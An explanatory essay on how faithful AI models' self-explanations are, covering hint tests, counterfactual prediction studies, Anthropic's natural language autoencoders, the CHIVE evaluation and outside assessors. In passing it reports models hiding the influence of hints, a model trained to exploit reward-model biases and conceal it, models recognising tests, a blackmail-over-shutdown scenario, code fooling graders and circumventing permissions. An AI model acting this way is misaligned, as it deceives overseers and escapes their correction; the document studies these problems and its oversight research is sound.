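Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. In these cases, the models mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user were among the least often mentioned, at 53.9%. These percentages are approximate because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

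Most users read only the reply, which reveals much less than the reasoning before it. Young searched both for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the replies. A keyword search is crude because a text can contain the word "hint" without saying that the hint mattered. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, therefore distinguishes the appearance of such words from faithfulness.

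Hint tests may understate how faithful chains of thought are on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model that can copy an answer from a hint doesn't need the reasoning. The same paper cites evidence that models often keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer.

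In 2025, Anthropic reported that its newer models seldom followed such hints. When a model ignores a hint, there is no influence for it to report, so the test can't show whether its explanations are complete. The company wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Many other models still follow hints, as Young's 10,276 cases show, so the tests remain useful for them. Even so, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November 2026 that no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI reported some, but measured different things. Google DeepMind had studied faithfulness in separate research but did not regularly include such tests in its safety reports.

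### Predicting the answers to changed questions

Another way to test an explanation is to measure how well it lets a reader predict the model's answers to variations of the original question. This is called *counterfactual simulatability*. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer is correct.

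Researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It said yes, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. Asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, it said no. The explanation was sensible and its facts were correct, but it didn't describe how GPT-4 answers questions about pork in Casablanca.

Chen and colleagues scored each explanation by generating related questions, discarding those it had no bearing on, and counting how often the model gave the answer that readers of the explanation expected. If an explanation bears on eight new questions and the model answers six of them as expected, the explanation's *precision* is 75%. GPT-4's explanations averaged 81% to 84% on general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers, where guessing would give about 50%. Chains of thought did no better than post hoc explanations.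 The correlation between how convincing people found an explanation and its precision was only about 0.01, so training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make them more accurate.

High precision doesn't prove that the explanation helped, since a reader might have guessed the same answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation:

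$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

A is the share of correct predictions. Suppose a chatbot refuses a loan application, and a reader who knows only about the refusal correctly predicts 70% of its decisions on similar applications. If the chatbot's explanation raises the share to 79%, the reader has gained 9 of the 30 percentage points available, or 30%.

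Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ only in age. Most of the cases came from real records. Five AI models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was largest for predicting diabetes (42.8%) and smallest for moral dilemmas about car crashes (6.0%).

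Some explanations were badly wrong. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so another capable model could have supplied most of what made the explanations useful after seeing only the question and the answer.

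### Do people predict better?

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested people as well as AI models. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and were asked to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. For example, the follow-up to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might ask about a sports car. In the second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation.

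| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy rose by about 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose by more than one point on the five-point scale. The study had no placebo explanation, so it cannot show how much of this came from the content of the explanations. Some may have come from practice, since the explanations appeared only in the second phase.

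Some of the volunteers' comments show how an explanation can mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, although the comparison didn't settle how GPT-4 would answer. The volunteers were students, from undergraduates to PhD candidates, who were generally interested in AI research, and eighteen of them used language models frequently. They were not lay users, and people with less experience might do worse.

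Hong and Roth report much larger gains for the two AI models that made the same kind of predictions, about 31 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger. These figures aren't comparable with the human result because the AI models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. In one typical set of questions, explanations raised the weaker model's score from 35.8% to 65.9%, mainly because it guessed on 77% of the questions instead of 44%. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 80.8% to 85.4%.

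The results from Mayne and colleagues may also not apply to people. Their AI predictors had to guess every time, which avoids the scoring problem, but nobody has shown that people would learn as much from the same explanations. In Hong and Roth's study, AI and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time.

### Training a model to explain itself

If models don't explain themselves well by default, developers could train them to, but this requires examples of correct explanations, which are hard to find. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, avoided this problem by asking narrow questions that they could answer with an experiment or an existing tool.

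For one kind of question, they added a hint to a multiple-choice question, removed it and ran the model again. The correct explanation stated whether the answer changed, and to what. For another, they edited the model's activations. While the model was completing "Paris is the capital of", they replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether its answer changed. They then trained copies of the model to predict these results without running the experiments, and trained a different model on the same task for comparison. The table shows how often each predicted the exact result for the model Qwen3-8B:

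| What changed | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| The activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although the questions were chosen so that removing it changed the answer about half the time. Training made a large difference, and the model trained to explain itself did better than a different model trained to explain it.

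In a third task, models described what kind of text activates an entry in a sparse autoencoder. The reference descriptions came from an automated tool, so they are less reliable than experimental results. Llama-3.1-8B again described its own entries better than Qwen3-8B did, and slightly better than a much larger Llama model. But two models closely related to Llama-3.1-8B did just as well, so the advantage seems to come from having activations similar to those of the model being described.

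Training a model to explain itself may also change how it behaves, which would make its explanations out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the explanations need not become outdated. They trained a model on explanations of its earlier behaviour while limiting how much its behaviour changed. Where its old and new behaviour differed on questions with hints, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although no training example described that behaviour. Without the limit on behaviour change, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

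These models are small and answer questions in a fixed form, such as what would happen if the hint were removed. A user who asks "why?" hasn't named a hint and may not know that anything in their message could have acted as one. Li and colleagues warn that people must always check such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Does a model know itself from the inside?

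A person can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Philosophers call this *privileged access*, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example to ask whether language models have anything similar. If models do, their explanations of themselves could contain information that no outside observer has.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the evidence doesn't establish that language models can introspect in any strong sense. They re-examined experiments in which models correctly predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the models may have been working from the input too. In another experiment, Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. Singh and colleagues tested a version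 of this on four other models and added cases in which ordinary text in the prompt suggested the concept. The models often reported an insertion in those cases too, so their reports may indicate only that something was unusual.

The advantage that Li and colleagues found has a similar, ordinary explanation. A model can predict how it would answer a question without the hint by working out an answer to that question, which doesn't require inspecting its own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall results mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but not reliable.

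People aren't fully reliable when they explain their own behaviour either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on a tool that puts a model's activations into words, describes experiments in which people gave coherent reasons that didn't fit the choice they had made. The experimenters could detect the mismatch only because they had a separate record of the choice.

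### Plausible text or imperfect evidence?

Self-explanations may merely sound right. Models learn to write coherent, agreeable prose, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Mayne and colleagues argue instead that self-explanations are flawed but contain real information about how a model will behave.

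The evidence favours the second reading for explanations on average, but it gives little reason to trust any particular explanation. It also suggests that a self-explanation is closer to an informed guess about the model than to a report from inside it. Such a guess may well help someone who wants to know roughly how a chatbot will treat similar cases. But self-explanations are an unreliable way to check whether an improper factor affected a decision, because the hint tests show that they often omit this kind of influence.

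Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to assess, not as accounts of how the model reached its answer. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Their advice seems right, but judging the argument is difficult for a user who asked the chatbot because they didn't know the subject.

Unlike someone with a refusal letter, a chatbot's user can run the model again. If a chatbot recommends a savings account and explains that the user wanted low risk, the user can start a new conversation, say that they don't mind risk, and see whether the recommendation changes. They would have to ask both versions several times and compare the results, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time, and even a missing comma can change its answer.

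## How well do AI companies' tools explain their own models, and who checks?

A chatbot's users can see only what it writes. The company that built it can also record its activations and run an *activation-reading tool*, which turns those numbers into something a person can read. Anthropic uses such tools when testing a model before release and publishes some of the findings in the model's *system card*, a report describing the model and its tests. Anthropic therefore builds both the model and the tool that explains it, and decides which explanations to publish.

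The 2017 criticism that experts judge their own explanations by intuition also applies to this arrangement. An AI company is even freer to do this than a lender. A loan applicant can test a refusal letter by paying off the debt and applying again, but someone who reads a system card can't repeat the analysis because they have no access to the model's activations.

### Turning activations into text

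In May 2026, Anthropic published a tool called a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Unlike a sparse autoencoder, whose entries somebody still has to interpret, an NLA rewrites an activation as a few short paragraphs of English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that it uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The *target model* stays as it is. Researchers feed it text and record its activation at one word.
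2. The *verbalizer* receives that activation and writes a description of it.
3. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Nobody knows what a correct description would say, so the researchers score the rebuilt activation instead. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to bring the copy closer to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report the score as the fraction of variance explained:

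$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. If producing the average gives a typical squared error of 1 and the NLA reduces it to 0.3, the NLA scores 0.7. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

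An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe its guess of what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations was enough for a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the researchers then trained it on the quality of the copy. They acknowledge that the first stage introduces unknown biases, and they found that the style of Claude's descriptions persisted to the end of training.

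### Why a good score doesn't guarantee a true explanation

Suppose the verbalizer mentions a Korean king called Jungjong whenever a text is about Korean history, even if the text never names him. The reconstructor trains alongside it and learns that "Jungjong" stands for Korean history, so it rebuilds the activation well. The description then gets a high score even though it is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

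Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, whose training goal does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They looked for the most extreme failure, a private code between the two copies, by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. This is reassuring about private codes, but the tests would not catch a problem like "Jungjong", which would also survive translation.

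Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLAs' descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which more training did not reduce. For example, a description of an activation from a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit wrongly listed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they reappeared in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim tended to damage the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

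Anyone with the original text can see that there was no white jacket. A claim that the model was planning to mislead someone is much harder to check, because no text records what the model was planning. The study of inventions covered only claims about the text, so we don't know the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning, which matter most in a system card. For a similar reason, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, an outside paper from July 2026, judges each claim in a description separately instead of giving the whole description one score.

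Anthropic presents the NLA as a tool that "does speak for itself", unlike earlier tools whose output only trained researchers could interpret. But its own researchers look for themes that recur across the descriptions and try to confirm their findings by other methods before fully trusting them. A lay reader who sees a single vivid NLA sentence in a system card would need to take the same precautions, but could not tell this from the plain English.

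### Leads that other evidence confirmed

The best argument for NLAs is that some of their leads turned out to be right. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began, and in one conversation they did so before the first obvious cue, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They confirmed this lead by searching the training data and finding such examples, so they didn't have to rely on the descriptions as proof.

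Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model would end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed related words to fit, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, and about half the time the new line ended in "mouse" or a rhyme for it. This is fairly good evidence that the description captured something the model used, though the edit often failed and sometimes produced garbled verse.

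Anthropic's main use for NLAs in safety testing, detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested, is harder to confirm. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and has a secret that could be used to blackmail him. If Claude recognises the scenario as a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. The researchers therefore read the NLA's descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to a test. They flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, although none of those responses mentioned a test, and 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. The figure for real conversations was under 1%.

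These figures moved in the expected direction when the researchers made the test questions more realistic, but they aren't estimates of how often the model suspects a test. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA flagged fewer responses than those in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, because 50 points can easily miss the relevant passage. The count also included descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which names the benchmark. A model could recognize that a problem looks like one from a benchmark without behaving any differently.

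### The auditing game

In an *auditing game*, researchers give a model a hidden flaw so they can check whether an investigator finds it. This game used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to seek high grades from its *reward model*, the model that grades responses during training, even when those grades were wrong. Its training documents included an invented Oxford study listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to hide this.

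An AI agent then questioned the model and tried to find the single motive behind its odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of its attempts with an NLA. Without an NLA it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

This is a much better test than a collection of striking examples, and the tool clearly helped, though the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. Two details make the result harder to interpret. The researchers adapted an earlier grading scheme because it gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. The change may well have been fair, but it favours the kind of evidence an NLA provides. The NLA also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the invented study too. When it wrote about "known reward model biases",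 the phrase may have come from that earlier learning and not from the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes this risk for tools of this type. An investigator can use the clue either way, but if it came from what the NLA had already learned, the text doesn't describe what the target model was computing at that moment.

### CHIVE: checking the tools against experiments

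Three months later, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, published a less favourable result. They tested explanations by counterfactual simulatability, that is, by whether they help predict the model's response to a changed prompt. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), collects examples in four steps:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts.
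2. An AI investigator reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one experiment at a time, and measures how much each changes the frequency of the behaviour.
4. A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's model Gemma made a mistake in a short program that generated a random number. The investigator suspected that the names of the program's inputs had misled it, so renaming them should prevent the mistake. If the mistake appeared in 24 of 30 responses with the old names and 3 of 30 with the new ones, that would show the names made a difference, even without knowing what happened inside Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured effects of the edits. They didn't assume the investigator's written explanation was correct, because a language model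 had produced it and it could easily leave something out.

They then gave these cases to a second AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8. It saw the *transcript* (the prompt and the response), the odd behaviour and one proposed edit, and had to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents had only the transcript. Others could also make five calls to one of three activation-reading tools:

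| Tool | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Answers to the agent's questions about an activation, from a model trained for this |
| Natural language autoencoder | A free description of an activation |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of the entries active at that point, each with a short description |

Agents given any of the three tools predicted the results no better than agents that had only read the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues had chosen these tools because each had proved useful in earlier auditing games. The result stayed the same when they repeated the test with two target models, agents from three model families and many settings, and when they tried to get the agents to use the tools better.

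The agents did use the tools, sometimes successfully. In the Gemma case, the NLA's description of the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max" pointed to the misleading names. But such successes were offset by cases where a tool missed the relevant fact or misled the agent. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the transcript. The agent had to determine whether one caused the other, but the descriptions almost never addressed this.

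This also helps reconcile CHIVE with the auditing game. In the game, the model was hiding its motive, so its responses contained little of what the investigator needed, whereas a careful reader in CHIVE could get most of the useful information from the transcript. An activation-reading tool seems more likely to help when the activations contain something the transcript leaves out.

### What this means for system cards

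Karvonen and colleagues write that Anthropic often uses tools like these in its system cards. They discuss whether their result applies there and give two main reasons why it may not. First, most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. A system card may deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool its grader, and the activations may represent that behaviour more clearly. Second, system cards tend to make claims about what a model believed, such as "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior", whereas CHIVE tested predictions about edits.

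They don't find either reason fully reassuring. The tools' failure on simple behaviours that anyone can check suggests they may also fail on complicated ones that are impossible to check. And a claim about belief often implies a prediction. For example, one system card said that a model viewed getting around its permissions "as a legitimate strategy". That is comforting only if the model would have held back had it seen the strategy as illegitimate, and the tools did not help the agents judge that kind of claim.

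In a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Samuel Marks calls CHIVE a fair test and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools. He still expects them to be most useful where experiments on prompts are hardest. For instance, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it has recognised a test. To find out, researchers would have to build a scenario realistic enough to fool the model, and he doubts they could do this if the scenario gave it a chance to kill someone. His argument is plausible, but it means the tools may help most where it is hardest to check whether they helped.

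Karvonen and colleagues advise that causal claims based on these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence", and that researchers should confirm them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They also suggest that system cards distinguish what a reader could see in the transcript from what only the tool revealed. Most case studies in system cards do not make this distinction, so it is usually impossible to tell how much the tool added.

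Karvonen and colleagues trained a small and a very large version of the language model Qwen to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answers, although the training included no questions about hints. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results.

### Criticism from the inside

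CHIVE counts against the strongest form of the 2017 charge, because its authors did not judge their own tools by intuition. Three of the four work at Anthropic and helped invent the NLA. The fourth, Adam Karvonen, was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and had earlier helped develop activation oracles. They compared agents using their tools with an agent that had none, found no benefit, and said so in the first lines of their post.

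A weaker form of the charge still holds. Anthropic had used NLAs in testing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so the tool was already influencing safety reports before CHIVE checked it. Outsiders also learn only about the checks that a company chooses to run and publish. In both the auditing game and CHIVE, AI agents used the tools, so neither experiment measured what a person understands after reading an NLA's description in a system card.

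Outsiders can do some of this work because Anthropic released the code, along with trained NLAs for several public models. Critics have since examined the method closely. But they can't run an NLA on Claude, because its activations are available only inside the company.

### Letting outsiders in

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let in outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it will show more to outsiders and let them report their conclusions. In October the company announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's.

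METR publishes its own assessments, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Newer evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic acknowledges approving their reports, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

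The power to redact has already affected METR's report of 5 November, which estimated how much faster Anthropic is now improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays METR's statement that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR took no payment for the work and disclosed the redactions, but readers can't judge the estimate for themselves. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies fear assessors could carry trade secrets to rivals. The information they want to protect can also be the information that shows how risky a model is.

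OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors, whose terms differ. Transluce, one of the four, gives the clearest account. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work, with access that Transluce says is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, sees the report first and can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of the text and may say whether the removals affected its conclusions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

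Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will publish two reports under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own proof before it can publish anything it learned only from talking to employees. It may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

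Explanations are at most a small part of what these assessors have agreed to examine:

| Assessor | Main subject | Connection with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Not a stated subject |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during a large training run, and the systems that monitor for it | Not a stated subject |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception | Can read the models' full reasoning |
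| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' controls | Will assess whether reasoning behind such behaviour is detectable |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Produces explanations of its own |

Apollo's question comes closest to a check on explanations. If a model can work against its developers without any sign of this in its written reasoning, that reasoning does not fully explain its behaviour. Apollo will examine only one kind of behaviour.

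OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, says that Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse the models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement gives OpenAI a second source of explanations, and somebody would have to check those as well.

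None of the announced tasks is to test whether the explanations in a system card are true. An assessor with METR's access to Anthropic could perhaps decide to test them, since a claim that a model "knew" it was concealing something bears on how risky the model is. But the public might not see the evidence. The unredacted version of Transluce's report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such assessors should see or how they should report it.
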